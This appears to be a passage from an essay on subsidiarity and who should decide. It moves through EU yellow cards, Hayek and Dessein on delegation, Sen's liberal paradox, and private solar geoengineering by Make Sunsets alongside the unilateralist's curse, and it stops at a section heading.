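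In 2013 the Commission proposed a European Public Prosecutor's Office to prosecute fraud against the Union's budget. A national prosecutor knows the local courts and companies better than an official in Luxembourg does. But if she drops a difficult case about misused EU subsidies, she saves her own office's time while taxpayers in other countries bear most of the loss. If prosecutors do neglect such cases, that is a good reason for a European office. The Commission kept its proposal. The governments couldn't agree unanimously, so twenty of them went ahead without the others. The Netherlands and Sweden, whose parliaments had objected, joined later.

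Posted workers are employees whose company sends them temporarily to another member state. In 2016 the Commission proposed that they generally receive the same pay as local workers instead of only the local minimum. Fourteen parliamentary chambers objected, from Denmark and ten countries in central and eastern Europe, where wages were lower and many companies sent workers west.

Subsidiarity was a weak objection to this proposal, because posting workers always involves two countries. If either sets the terms alone, Belgium may ignore the Polish builder who loses his job when his employer can no longer offer a lower price, and Poland may ignore the Belgian builder whom that price undercuts. The parliaments' complaint about what the law would do to their citizens was reasonable, but it was about the law's content and doesn't show that either country should have decided alone.

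There seems to have been no fourth yellow card by November 2026. The Commission received 14 reasoned opinions in 2024, compared with 65 in 2016, and 6 of the 14 came from the Swedish parliament. The proposal that drew the most objections that year, on how to calculate the taxable income of large companies, drew objections worth 6 votes. National parliaments were more active in 2025, sending 453 opinions of all kinds, but The Brussels Times' *EU parliaments submit record opinions as subsidiarity debate intensifies in 2025* mentions no yellow card in its account of the Commission's annual report.

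It is hard to tell whether the lack of cards is good news. The Commission may have become better at staying within its domain. Parliaments may also have decided that a review by the Commission is not worth eight weeks of work, particularly after the Commission kept two of the three proposals. According to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*, the Commission opposes lowering the threshold.

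### What officials at the centre can't know

The best-known argument for leaving decisions to people on the spot came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing against central planning. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that planners were wrong to assume someone could collect all the facts needed to calculate the best use of a country's resources. Many of those facts are what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", and no single person ever has them all.

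One of his examples was a shipper who earns his living by finding cargo for steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full. The shipper may have no scientific knowledge, but he knows that a certain vessel has room this week. If he had to report this to a ministry and wait for instructions, the ship would probably leave before they arrived. Statistics wouldn't help the ministry much, because officials produce them by adding together things that differ in place or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

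Hayek recognised that the shipper also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he thought the price system provided that knowledge. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and people all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know what happened. The price is all they need to know about the rest of the economy to make their own decisions. Hayek rejected the overview condition for most economic decisions because he thought nobody needed the overview.

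Hayek's argument supports Pius's principle better than it supports the treaty. An official in Stockholm may know as little as one in Brussels about a half-empty ship in Gothenburg, so the argument gives the shipper a reason to resist both. It still gives the member states some support where national institutions depend on local habits. For example, a country's employers and unions may settle strikes by relying on understandings they have never written down.

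### Costs that fall on other people

Prices leave out costs that nobody has to pay for. For much of the twentieth century, potash mines in Alsace discharged waste salt into the Rhine, which harmed growers in the Netherlands who watered their plants from the river. The mines' managers knew far more about potash than any Dutch official did, but the damage downstream was a spillover that didn't appear in the mines' accounts.

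People who decide locally may fail to see a spillover, or they may see it and not count it. Better information corrects only the first problem. If the mine managers had been unaware of the damage, a letter from the growers might have been enough. By the 1970s a Dutch nursery was suing the mines, so the managers certainly knew, but they still had little reason to spend money for the benefit of strangers in another country.

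Hayek accepted the basic point. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he wrote that some harmful effects of deforestation, farming methods and factory smoke spread beyond the owner's property, and that in these cases society has to find a substitute for the price system. He and a defender of the European prosecutor could therefore agree on the principle but disagree about how often such cases arise.

The economist Wallace Oates stated the trade-off more precisely in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If a public service has no spillovers and a central government can't provide it for less, letting each locality choose its own level is at least as good as imposing one level on everyone, and usually better because people in different places want different things. Large spillovers or large savings from central provision weaken the case for local choice. Oates also assumed that central policy would be uniform,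 and local choice has less of an advantage over a central government that can treat each place differently.

Spillovers justify moving a decision up only to the level that includes the people affected. Portugal, for example, didn't need a say over salt in the Rhine. The countries affected may not need a higher authority either, because they can bargain. In 1976 the countries along the Rhine agreed to reduce the discharges and share the cost, with the Dutch paying 34 per cent even though they were the main victims. France didn't ratify the agreement until 1985, partly because people in Alsace objected to a plan to pump the salt underground.

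A critic of centralisation could fairly call this a success for cooperation between states, but the growers might reply that they waited nine years and their own country paid a third of the cost. Whether states can "sufficiently" solve a problem depends a good deal on how long the victims should have to wait.

### When should the better-informed party decide?

Often the party that knows the facts is not the one that cares about everyone affected. In "Authority and Communication in Organizations" (2002), Wouter Dessein studied this situation mathematically to determine when a superior should delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate. He compared delegating the decision with keeping it and taking the subordinate's advice, building on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 analysis of how much a biased adviser can credibly communicate.

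Suppose Lena manages irrigation for a farming district, and every spring someone must decide how much water the district takes from a river. The right amount, allowing for the farms downstream, lies between 0 and 1 million cubic metres, and every amount in that range is equally likely. Lena has seen the fields and knows the right amount, while the national water board knows only the range. But Lena answers to the farmers in her own district, so she always wants to take 0.1 million cubic metres more than the right amount. The loss from taking the wrong amount is the square of the error, measured in millions of cubic metres, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as one of 0.1.

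If Lena decides, she is always wrong by 0.1, so the loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the board decides without asking her, its best choice is the middle of the range, 0.5. Its error then varies from 0 to 0.5, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is more than eight times the loss when Lena decides.

As a compromise, the board could ask Lena and then make the decision itself, but she has a reason to exaggerate. If the board believes her, she will add 0.1 to the true figure. If it subtracts 0.1 from whatever she says, she will add 0.2. The board therefore can't trust any exact figure she gives, though a vague answer can be credible.

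Suppose Lena may say only "low" or "high", and the board takes "low" to mean between 0 and 0.3 and "high" to mean between 0.3 and 1. The board chooses the middle of the band she names, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is exactly 0.3, Lena wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. When the right amount is lower than 0.3 she prefers 0.15, and when it is higher she prefers 0.65, so she has no reason to lie. The bands have to be unequal for her to be truthful. If the dividing line were at 0.5, Lena would say "high" whenever the right amount was above 0.4.

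The average squared error within a band is the square of its width divided by 12. The right amount falls in the low band 30 per cent of the time and in the high band 70 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is:

0.3 × (0.3² ÷ 12) + 0.7 × (0.7² ÷ 12) ≈ 0.031

Advice has reduced the board's loss from 0.083 to 0.031, but the board would still do better to let Lena decide and accept a loss of 0.01. It can't get better advice by offering her three answers. For her to answer honestly, each band must be wider than the one below it by four times her bias, here 0.4. With three bands, the second would be at least 0.4 wide and the third at least 0.8, which add up to more than the full range of 1.

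The same calculation works for other biases. If Lena's bias is *b*, the loss when she decides is *b*². The board does better deciding without her advice when *b*² is greater than 1/12, which means *b* is greater than about 0.29.

| Lena's bias | Lena decides | Board decides after advice | Board decides uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
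| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In this version of the model, asking for advice and then deciding is never the best choice. Once Lena's bias reaches 0.25, even "low" and "high" stop being credible, because the high band would have to be at least 1 wider than the low one. With a smaller bias, she can give useful advice, but the board loses more from its vagueness than it would from her bias if she made the decision. So the board should let her decide if her bias is below 0.29 and ignore her if it is higher.

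That surprising result depends on assumptions that often fail. In the model, the board can't check anything Lena tells it, and she loses nothing by exaggerating. A real water board could measure the river, ask a second manager or remember that she exaggerated last year, and any of these would make her advice more useful. Dessein's result is therefore strongest for one-off decisions that depend on information an outsider can't verify.

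Dessein and Hayek also explain the centre's ignorance differently. In Dessein's model, Lena could describe the facts, but the board can't trust her because she is biased. Without that bias, she would tell it the right amount. Hayek's shipper might be honest and still be unable to pass on what he knows in time. Some failures of communication fit neither explanation. For example, engineers' warnings about the space shuttle Challenger never reached the officials who approved the launch.

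### What a good picture of the whole requires

A good picture of the whole includes both the local facts and the spillovers, but neither part needs to be perfect. If the board cares equally about every farm but knows nothing about this year's fields, its loss is 0.083. Lena, who knows everything about the fields but gives too little weight to the farms downstream, has a loss of 0.01. Plato's guardians would be in the board's position if the farmers sent them no reports.

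However, rough knowledge can be enough. Suppose the board takes its own measurements and learns only which third of the range the right amount falls in. If it chooses the middle of that third, its expected loss is about 0.0093, slightly less than Lena's. In general, the board should make the decision if its typical error is smaller than Lena's bias. More precisely stated, then, the overview condition requires the person with the overview to be less wrong about the facts than the local decision-maker is about outsiders' interests, but not to know more than everyone else.

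One person may not need to have both kinds of knowledge. The board could let Lena decide but forbid her to take more than 0.9. She would then be free in most years and restrained when her bias does no good, and the expected loss would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The Union does something similar when it passes a directive, a law that sets a result and lets the member states choose how to achieve it. The board could also make Lena's district pay for the damage downstream. If the payment matches the damage, she has no reason to take too much and should make the decision herself.

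All these figures depend on the board having the right aim, and a central authority has a good picture of the whole only if it counts the people who lose from its decision. Lena's farmers might say that the board is the biased party, because more voters live downstream. If it therefore chooses 0.2 less than it should, its expected loss when uninformed rises from 0.083 to about 0.123, and Lena's bias would have to exceed 0.35 before the board did better. The parliaments that objected to the law on posted workers could make the same complaint, since governments in richer countries had an interest in describing protection for their own workers as fairness to everyone.

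The Union also has to examine the evidence before it legislates. In 2020 it required lorries in international transport to return to their company's home country every eight weeks, a duty the European Parliament and the Council had added during their negotiations. Lithuania and several other states challenged the duty, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 2024. The case was about proportionality rather than subsidiarity. Parliament and the Council could weigh the interests of every country involved, but they couldn't show that they had had enough information to judge whether the duty was proportionate. The Court therefore didn't need to decide whether it was.

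## Private spheres against unanimous preference: Sen's paradox

The salt in the Rhine damaged Dutch growers' crops, but other decisions bother people without damaging anything they own, as when a man paints his bedroom a colour his neighbours can't stand. Most people would say the walls are his own business, even if all the neighbours object. The economist Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, turned this opinion into a mathematical condition. He proved that no rule for making collective decisions can always satisfy it and also respect people's unanimous preferences. The proof is a severe test of the responsibility condition because it needs only two people, each with a domain of as few as one decision.

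### Sen's conditions

The options in Sen's theorem are social states, which are complete descriptions of a society, including the colour of everybody's walls. Each person ranks the states from best to worst, and a rule combines these rankings into a social ranking, which society uses to choose. The social ranking must not run in a circle. If society ranked pink above white, white above yellow and yellow above pink, it would have no best option, because it would rank another colour above whichever one it picked.

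A person is decisive over a pair of states if society must rank that pair as he does, whatever anyone else prefers. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair. The Pareto principle requires society to rank one state above another if everyone prefers it. The condition of unrestricted preferences requires the rule for forming society's ranking to work for every possible combination of personal rankings, including those that reflect strong preferences about other people's private lives.

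Sen had in mind private choices, such as whether to have pink or white walls or whether to sleep on one's back or belly, but the formal definition of minimal liberalism isn't limited to private matters. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) points out that if the options were policies on state surveillance, the condition would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over some aspect of surveillance. So someone has to decide which matters are private before applying the theorem.

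### One copy of a book

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel whose publisher was acquitted of obscenity in London in 1960. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

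| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

If what a man reads is his own affair, Prude should be decisive between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Lewd should likewise be decisive between reading it himself and nobody reading it. The social ranking follows in three steps:

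1. Prude prefers nobody reading to reading it himself, so society ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers reading it himself to nobody reading, so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so society ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

The last step makes society's ranking circular. If society gives the book to Prude, it overrides his decision not to read it. If it locks the book away, it overrides Lewd's decision to read it. If it gives the book to Lewd, it chooses an option that both men like less than giving it to Prude.

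Steps 1 and 2 come from minimal liberalism and are consistent with each other, since together they rank Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it last. Step 3 comes from the Pareto principle. The condition of unrestricted preferences requires the rule to cover preferences like these two men's. If Prude didn't mind what Lewd read, he would rank reading the book himself last, and the two men would have no unanimous preference for society to respect.

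In the book example, both men's pairs include "nobody reads", but the proof doesn't depend on this overlap. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, uses a case from Julian Blau in which one person is decisive between x and y and another between z and w. The first ranks the options w, x, y, z, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's decision puts x above y, and both people prefer y to z. The second person's decision puts z above w, and both prefer w to x, which completes a cycle. Each is a meddler in the sense that, in his ranking, the gap between the other person's two options is wider than the gap between his own two. If both people were decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about it would be enough to create a contradiction.

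Sen's result is in one way harder to avoid than Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required society to rank any two options only by how people rank those two. Sen's proof doesn't use this requirement, so considering how people rank the other options as well doesn't remove the circle.

### Private until somebody objects

The economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham denied that Sen had described liberalism correctly. They argued that there is no general presumption in favour of leaving choices to one person when those choices affect the welfare of others. On this view, liberals need not defend Lewd's reading, because it distresses Prude.

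Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this kind of liberalism an "empty box". It defends a person's freedom only while nobody objects, which he argued the Pareto principle already requires. The liberalism axiom in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) supports his argument. It covers only choices that leave everyone else exactly as well off, and it is compatible with a form of the Pareto principle.

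Sen's reply seems right, because if domains ended wherever somebody else minded, people could shrink their neighbours' domains by taking offence more easily. The Dutch growers had a better complaint than Prude has, because the salt would have harmed their plants whatever they thought about it. Some spillovers are harder to classify. A neighbour's trombone practice at three in the morning causes no damage apart from the annoyance, but few people would call it his own business.

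### Two people choosing shirts

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that private domains can conflict with one another even if society ignores the Pareto principle. He gave people slightly larger domains than Sen had. If Ian may choose pink walls over white when his neighbours' walls are yellow, it would be odd to take the choice away from him when they paint theirs blue. Gibbard therefore made each person decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's private matter.

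Suppose Colin and Nora each own a white shirt and a blue one. Colin likes to match Nora, and Nora likes to look different from Colin. If both wear white, Nora would prefer blue, and because it is her shirt, society must rank "Colin white, Nora blue" above "both white". Colin would then prefer blue too, so "both blue" ranks above "Colin white, Nora blue". Nora would then prefer white, so "Colin blue, Nora white" ranks above "both blue". Colin would then prefer white too, so "both white" ranks above "Colin blue, Nora white". The social ranking therefore forms a cycle through all four outcomes, even without the Pareto principle.

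The trouble comes from how Gibbard's condition assigns the rights. Changing one person's shirt at a time can lead through a series of outcomes and back to the first without retracing any step. Suzumura shows that society can respect all the rights, whatever people prefer, if and only if the assignment of rights contains no such loop. The book example has no loop, which is why the two men's rights were compatible until the Pareto principle was added.

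Gibbard tried protecting a choice only when a person prefers it unconditionally. Colin wants to wear white only if Nora does, so his preference would lose its protection. This stops the rights from clashing with each other, but they can still clash with the Pareto principle. For example, Alan prefers white bedroom walls and Boris prefers yellow, whatever the other does, but each cares even more that the other's walls are the colour he himself prefers. If both decorate their own rooms as they like, Alan's walls are white and Boris's are yellow. Both men would prefer the reverse, with Alan's walls yellow and Boris's white.

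### Nozick's reply

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to build rights into the social ranking of options. In his view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society can then rank the options that remain. If Nozick has a right to live in either New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, options with him in New York drop out of the social ranking.

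This works well for the shirt example. Colin and Nora each put on a shirt, and their choices settle the outcome. One of them will be disappointed, but neither can complain that somebody else chose their clothes. In the book example, Prude declines to read the book and Lewd reads it, which leaves nothing for society to rank.

However, both men still wish that Prude had the book. Nozick avoids the circle by refusing to let this shared preference override the men's own choices, so in effect he gives up the Pareto principle for private matters. Sen himself had concluded that people with liberal values might have to do this. Nozick therefore accepts the theorem, and he needs to explain why rights should take priority when everyone would be happier otherwise.

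### Rights as permitted moves

Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura made Nozick's idea more precise in "Individual Rights Revisited" (1992), building on work by Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden. They describe rights with a game form, which lists the players, the moves each may make, the possible outcomes, and which outcome follows from each combination of moves, but not what the players want. A person with a right may choose any of her permitted moves, and nobody else may use a forbidden move to stop her. For example, a host may choose whether to invite a guest, and an invited guest may choose whether to come, but the guest may not force her way in.

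Gaertner and colleagues argue that Sen's version can count a right as violated when it wasn't. Suppose Colin and Nora must dress without knowing what the other will wear, and each cautiously chooses the shirt whose worst outcome is less bad. Colin most dislikes being in white while Nora is in blue, so he wears blue. Nora most dislikes both of them being in blue, so she wears white. Colin would have preferred both of them in white, and if he is decisive between that and the actual outcome, society has violated his right under Sen's version. But Colin chose the blue shirt himself and nobody interfered, so although he has reason to regret his guess about Nora, he can't reasonably say that he lacked a free choice.

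This is a strong objection to defining a domain by the results a person prefers. Sen replied to such arguments that some rights don't involve a person's own moves. A Hindu may have a right to cremation by Hindu rites, although he will be dead when they are carried out. Gaertner and colleagues answer that another person can act for him by doing what he would have chosen. This seems sensible, but it means that somebody has to find out what the dead man preferred, so his preferences matter again.

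Describing rights as moves removes Gibbard's problem, because some outcome always follows from the shirts people put on. The conflict with the Pareto principle remains. Suzumura shows this by giving Prude and Lewd a copy of the book each:

| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Neither reads | Both read |
| Second | Only Prude reads | Only Prude reads |
| Third | Only Lewd reads | Only Lewd reads |
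| Worst | Both read | Neither reads |

Prude is happier not reading, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd is happier reading, whatever Prude does. So only Lewd reads, although both men would prefer that only Prude did. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

Choosing rights unanimously beforehand doesn't prevent the conflict. Suzumura constructs a case in which two people both prefer a system that lets each choose his own religion and reading to one in which society picks a common religion. When they use these freedoms, they end up with an outcome that both like less than another possible one. Gaertner and colleagues suspect that the conflict arises under "virtually every plausible concept of individual rights". *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* gives some support for this by arguing that Philip Pettit's account of freedom, as not being subject to another's arbitrary power,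 faces a version of Sen's paradox. It also argues that ruling out awkward preferences is not an easy way to escape the paradox.

### Could Prude and Lewd make a deal?

Gibbard pointed to a libertarian tradition in which people may bargain their rights away. Under his final proposal, a person's right lapses if using it would leave them no better off once everyone else had responded. In the bedroom example, this gives Alan yellow walls and Boris white ones. Suzumura found this hard to accept, since each man gets a colour he dislikes on his own walls. But both men prefer this to what they would get by decorating separately, so the result is less strange if they have agreed to it.

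Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan proposed such an agreement in 1987. In the case with one copy of the book, the two men could swap decisions. Lewd would decide whether Prude or nobody reads it, and would choose Prude. Prude would decide whether Lewd or nobody reads it, and would choose nobody. Society could then rank Prude reading first, nobody reading second and Lewd reading last, without any circularity. Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it.

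Suzumura objects that it is paternalism to let one man decide, by his own tastes, what another reads. This objection is too hasty if both men have agreed, because people often pay a trainer to tell them what to eat. But a trainer serves the client's aims, while Lewd would be pursuing his own, so Prude has more reason than the client to want to be able to withdraw.

It would also be difficult to make the men keep the deal. Each has a reason to break his promise, because Prude would still rather not read and Lewd, if he has his own copy, would still rather read it whether or not Prude reads his. If there is only one copy, Prude can stop Lewd from reading it by keeping it. But to check that Prude keeps his own promise, someone would have to watch him read or question him about the plot. With two copies, someone would also have to check that Lewd wasn't reading his in private. Enforcing the contract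 would destroy much of the privacy that made reading a personal matter.

English and American courts generally refuse to order anyone to perform a personal service, though they may award damages. To award damages here, a judge would have to set a sum for Prude's failure to finish a novel. The men could agree on a penalty in advance, but somebody would still have to prove the breach.

Prude and Lewd may be able to keep a bargain without a court if they know each other well. A couple can take turns choosing films, for instance, because someone who walks out of the other's choice this week may not get his own next week. Prude and Lewd also don't need to trade their rights to decide. Prude can read the book and Lewd can leave it alone, each using his own right and remaining free to stop. This is compatible with the responsibility condition, but the bargain lasts only as long as they trust each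 other.

### Caring about other people's domains

If people care about what happens in one another's domains and don't reach a deal, a society that follows the responsibility condition must sometimes accept an outcome even when everyone prefers another available one.

In 1976, Sen proposed limiting the Pareto principle by separating what a person prefers from what he wants society to count. Suzumura sets out the proposal formally. Here, a liberal person is someone who asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit with everybody's decisions about their own private matters. If Prude is liberal, he may still wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book, but he doesn't ask society to act on his preference for reading it in Lewd's place. The two then no longer both ask for Prude to read it, so Lewd gets the book. The result is the same if only Lewd is liberal. Suzumura proves that one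 liberal person is enough to resolve the conflict in a group of any size, provided the rights contain no loop, because one person's restraint breaks unanimity.

A critic can fairly object that this restraint leaves both men worse off by their own standards. Someone who knew both rankings could give Prude the book and make sure he read it, and the overview condition seems to support this. Prude does prefer this to Lewd reading the book, but he has not agreed to let anyone make him read it, and preferring an outcome is different from consenting to have someone impose it. On the control reading, the well-informed outsider may suggest a deal to the two men but must leave the decision to them.

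Gibbard's example requires a further concession, that a domain must consist of what a person may do or choose, without guaranteeing the overall result he wants. Colin's domain can include which shirt he wears but not whether he matches Nora, because that depends equally on her.

It is harder to say how often the conflict with unanimity matters in practice. Suzumura's example is a town where large stores would make shopping more efficient but drive small shopkeepers out of business. Efficiency conflicts with the shopkeepers' claims here, but this isn't an instance of Sen's theorem, since the shopkeepers presumably don't want the large stores, though they might if the stores paid them enough. Without such payments, a town will rarely agree unanimously about anything, so Sen's conflict is more likely to arise between two people who share a house.

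## Acting alone on a shared atmosphere: private solar geoengineering

Sen started by giving each person a domain. The stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 kilometres up, is in nobody's domain, although changes there can affect everyone. Since 2022 an American company called Make Sunsets has used balloons to release sulphur dioxide into it. The gas forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight, and large amounts cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released enough to cool it by about half a degree Celsius. Releasing the gas to cool the planet deliberately is a form of solar geoengineering.

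### What the company released

Luke Iseman, who founded Make Sunsets with Andrew Song, made his first two launches in Mexico in April 2022, months before incorporating the company. According to MIT Technology Review's *A startup says it's begun releasing particles into the atmosphere* (2022), he pumped a few grams of sulphur dioxide into weather balloons and estimated how much helium would carry them into the stratosphere, where he expected them to burst. That December, Iseman announced the launches in *Actively Launching* (2022), a post to an online discussion group, and offered "cooling credits" for sale. The company claims that each credit offsets the warming from one tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. When a group member asked for details, Iseman replied that he had released several grams and couldn't be certain the balloons had reached the stratosphere.

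The Mexican government objected on 13 January 2023 in *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023), a statement by Conacyt, the national science council. It complained that the company had launched without warning or the consent of the government or nearby communities, and promised to prohibit such experiments on Mexican territory. It repeated the promise in April in Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023).

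Make Sunsets kept operating in the United States. Michigan Public's *Startups want to cool Earth by reflecting sunlight* (2024) describes the founders preparing a launch on the outskirts of Silicon Valley in late 2023. In April 2025 a senior official in the air office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to the founders that the agency was evaluating whether the Clean Air Act applied to them (Tardif, 2025). She gave them thirty days to answer a list of questions and warned of penalties if they didn't. EPA (2025) announced the inquiry the next day, noting that the company claimed more than 124 releases and that the agency didn't know where it launched its balloons or got its gas. The company answered that it was open to regulation, according to *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter's review of the year.

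The EPA also said that Mexico had already banned the company, which seems to have been wrong. Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* carries a notice that its editors removed an incorrect EPA statement about a ban. Mexico did announce a ban, but it may never have made it law.

The company had reported releasing only about 0.1 tons in total by May 2025, according to the EPA's *Government Action* page. Cohen's *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks*, a hostile article, cites a *Washington Post* figure of just over 240 pounds for 2025 and says that lowering temperatures would take millions of tons. The company was still selling credits in December 2026. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) found no public federal order to stop it. The company's own accounts showed about $527,000 in cash, enough for 13 months.

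Inside Climate News points out that the company's balloons release less of the gas than one cross-country flight. The airline is therefore the worse offender on the any-effect reading of the responsibility condition. The control reading distinguishes them because the airline wants to move passengers and emits sulphur as a side effect, while Iseman wants to change the temperature. He can't do that with a hundred kilograms a year. If his launches wrong anyone outside the places where he makes them, it is mainly because they are steps towards launches large enough to affect the temperature.

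### Who is responsible for the stratosphere?

Each country controls the airspace above its own territory, so Mexico was entitled to object to the balloons. But winds in the stratosphere spread the gas around the world, and no government or international body has authority over the combined result. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* describes the international law on geoengineering as a "hodgepodge" of treaties made for other purposes. Avila's *Geoingenieria Climatica*, which presents the Mexican government's position, names two that might apply: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

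Mexico relies on a moratorium that the parties to the biodiversity convention adopted in 2010, but that decision isn't binding and exempts small scientific studies. The United States never joined the convention.

American law leaves a similar gap. The EPA says that Congress has passed no law solely about solar geoengineering. A 1972 law requires anyone who plans to modify the weather to report it at least ten days beforehand to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which keeps a public list of the reports but doesn't regulate the activity. Make Sunsets therefore has to report its launches, but it isn't clear that any federal agency can stop them. In July 2025 the EPA was still reviewing whether it had the power to do so. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned solar geoengineering.

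Under general international law, a state must also take care that activities on its territory don't seriously damage the environment beyond its borders, much as a lorry driver must take care not to injure cyclists. The American government must therefore take care that a dangerous release doesn't harm Mexico, but this duty doesn't give it the right to choose the planet's temperature.

Iseman thinks he needs nobody's permission. In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, he says that he was acting in an emergency, that nobody had asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change, and that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". The people who burned the coal and oil didn't consult him or farmers in India, and a farmer whose monsoon might change could make the same complaint about Iseman. The emergency exception that covered the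 neighbour's roof doesn't cover him, because it allows only what the emergency requires, and the emergency doesn't require a few balloons that cannot cool anything. If he could release enough to affect the climate, some governments would be entitled to refuse permission, and at least one already has.

### The most optimistic estimate decides

Even if Iseman and everyone else who might cool the planet cared only about the common good, there would still be the problem that Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (revised version in *Social Epistemology*, 2016). In one of the paper's examples, twenty technologically advanced countries can each cool the planet alone. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so its estimate decides the outcome for everyone.

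The idea comes from auctions. If ten oil companies each estimate how much oil a field holds and then bid for it, the winner is usually the company that overestimated the most, and it often pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. In the geoengineering example, the most optimistic estimate also determines what happens.

Bostrom and colleagues put this into a simple model. A project has a true value, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates it with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Say the true value is −1, so the project does harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent then goes ahead by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If *p* is that probability and *N* agents judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

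1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With five agents this is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58 per cent. The table also gives figures for a project that does as much good as the other does harm.

| Agents able to act | Someone acts, true value −1 | Someone acts, true value +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 97% | almost 100% |

No agent in the model is selfish or biased towards action, and each is right 84 per cent of the time, but the group carries out most of its bad projects once five or more agents can act.

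The real risk can be lower or higher than in the model. If the agents have all read the same few studies, their errors will be similar, and twenty agents may be hardly more dangerous than one. But a company that sells cooling credits has a financial incentive to judge cooling favourably. If such incentives raise every agent's estimate by half a unit, the chance that at least one of five carries out the bad project rises from 58 to 84 per cent.

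### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone who can act alone for the common good, and knows that others can too, should become less likely to act, by enough to remove the group's bias toward acting.

If the agents share their data and reasoning, the optimist may learn what the others noticed and change its mind. This is the best method where it works, but the agents may not know about each other, and well-informed people often still disagree. Sharing the facts is also sometimes unsafe. A scientist who wonders whether to publish a method for making a dangerous virus can't ask every colleague without spreading the method.

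An agent can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only when everybody else has held back, so it should ask how good the project is likely to be if its own estimate is the highest. Sensible bidders in an auction lower their bids for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best correction when projects are as likely to be good as bad and their values vary about as much as the errors do. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above about 1. With four agents, this correction reduces the chance that somebody carries out the project worth −1 from about 50 to about 9 per cent. It also reduces the chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead, from almost certain to about 94 per cent.

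Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, so the third method changes only what agents do, not what they believe. Each agent defers to a rule about who decides. It can follow existing laws and customs, or call a vote among those able to act and accept the result. If it can't hold a vote, it can act only when it thinks a majority would approve. A majority vote among the five agents in the example would approve the bad project only about 3 per cent of the time.

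Bostrom and colleagues also mention a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person alone decides. Even this reduces the risk from 58 to 16 per cent, although height has no bearing on judgement. Because the rule assigns a domain arbitrarily, it gives slight support to the responsibility condition. People may have reason to respect domains that are accidents of history, because one fallible decision-maker makes fewer bad interventions than five who can each act alone. The overview condition helps in a different way, because if the group chooses someone whose errors are typically half as large, the risk drops to about 2 per cent.

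The principle of conformity is nevertheless a different rule, because it depends on how many others could act, whereas the responsibility condition depends on who is in charge. If only one company in the world knew how to cool the planet, it would not have to hold back because of the unilateralist's curse, but it would still be deciding something that nobody had put it in charge of. Conversely, five scientists who made a discovery together may each have every right to publish it. The responsibility condition wouldn't stop the most optimistic of them from publishing, but the principle of conformity might.

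The two rules also differ on who should be asked. A vote among those able to act would let a few balloon companies and rich countries decide about everyone's weather. Bostrom and colleagues admit this looks odd when millions of other people would feel the effects and object. They add that such a vote may be skewed, since a country that thought geoengineering was a bad idea may never have developed the ability and so would have no vote. They leave the question open. The responsibility condition gives a reason to prefer a wider vote, because being able to alter the atmosphere doesn't put a company or country in charge of it.

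### Have people who acted alone done more good than harm?
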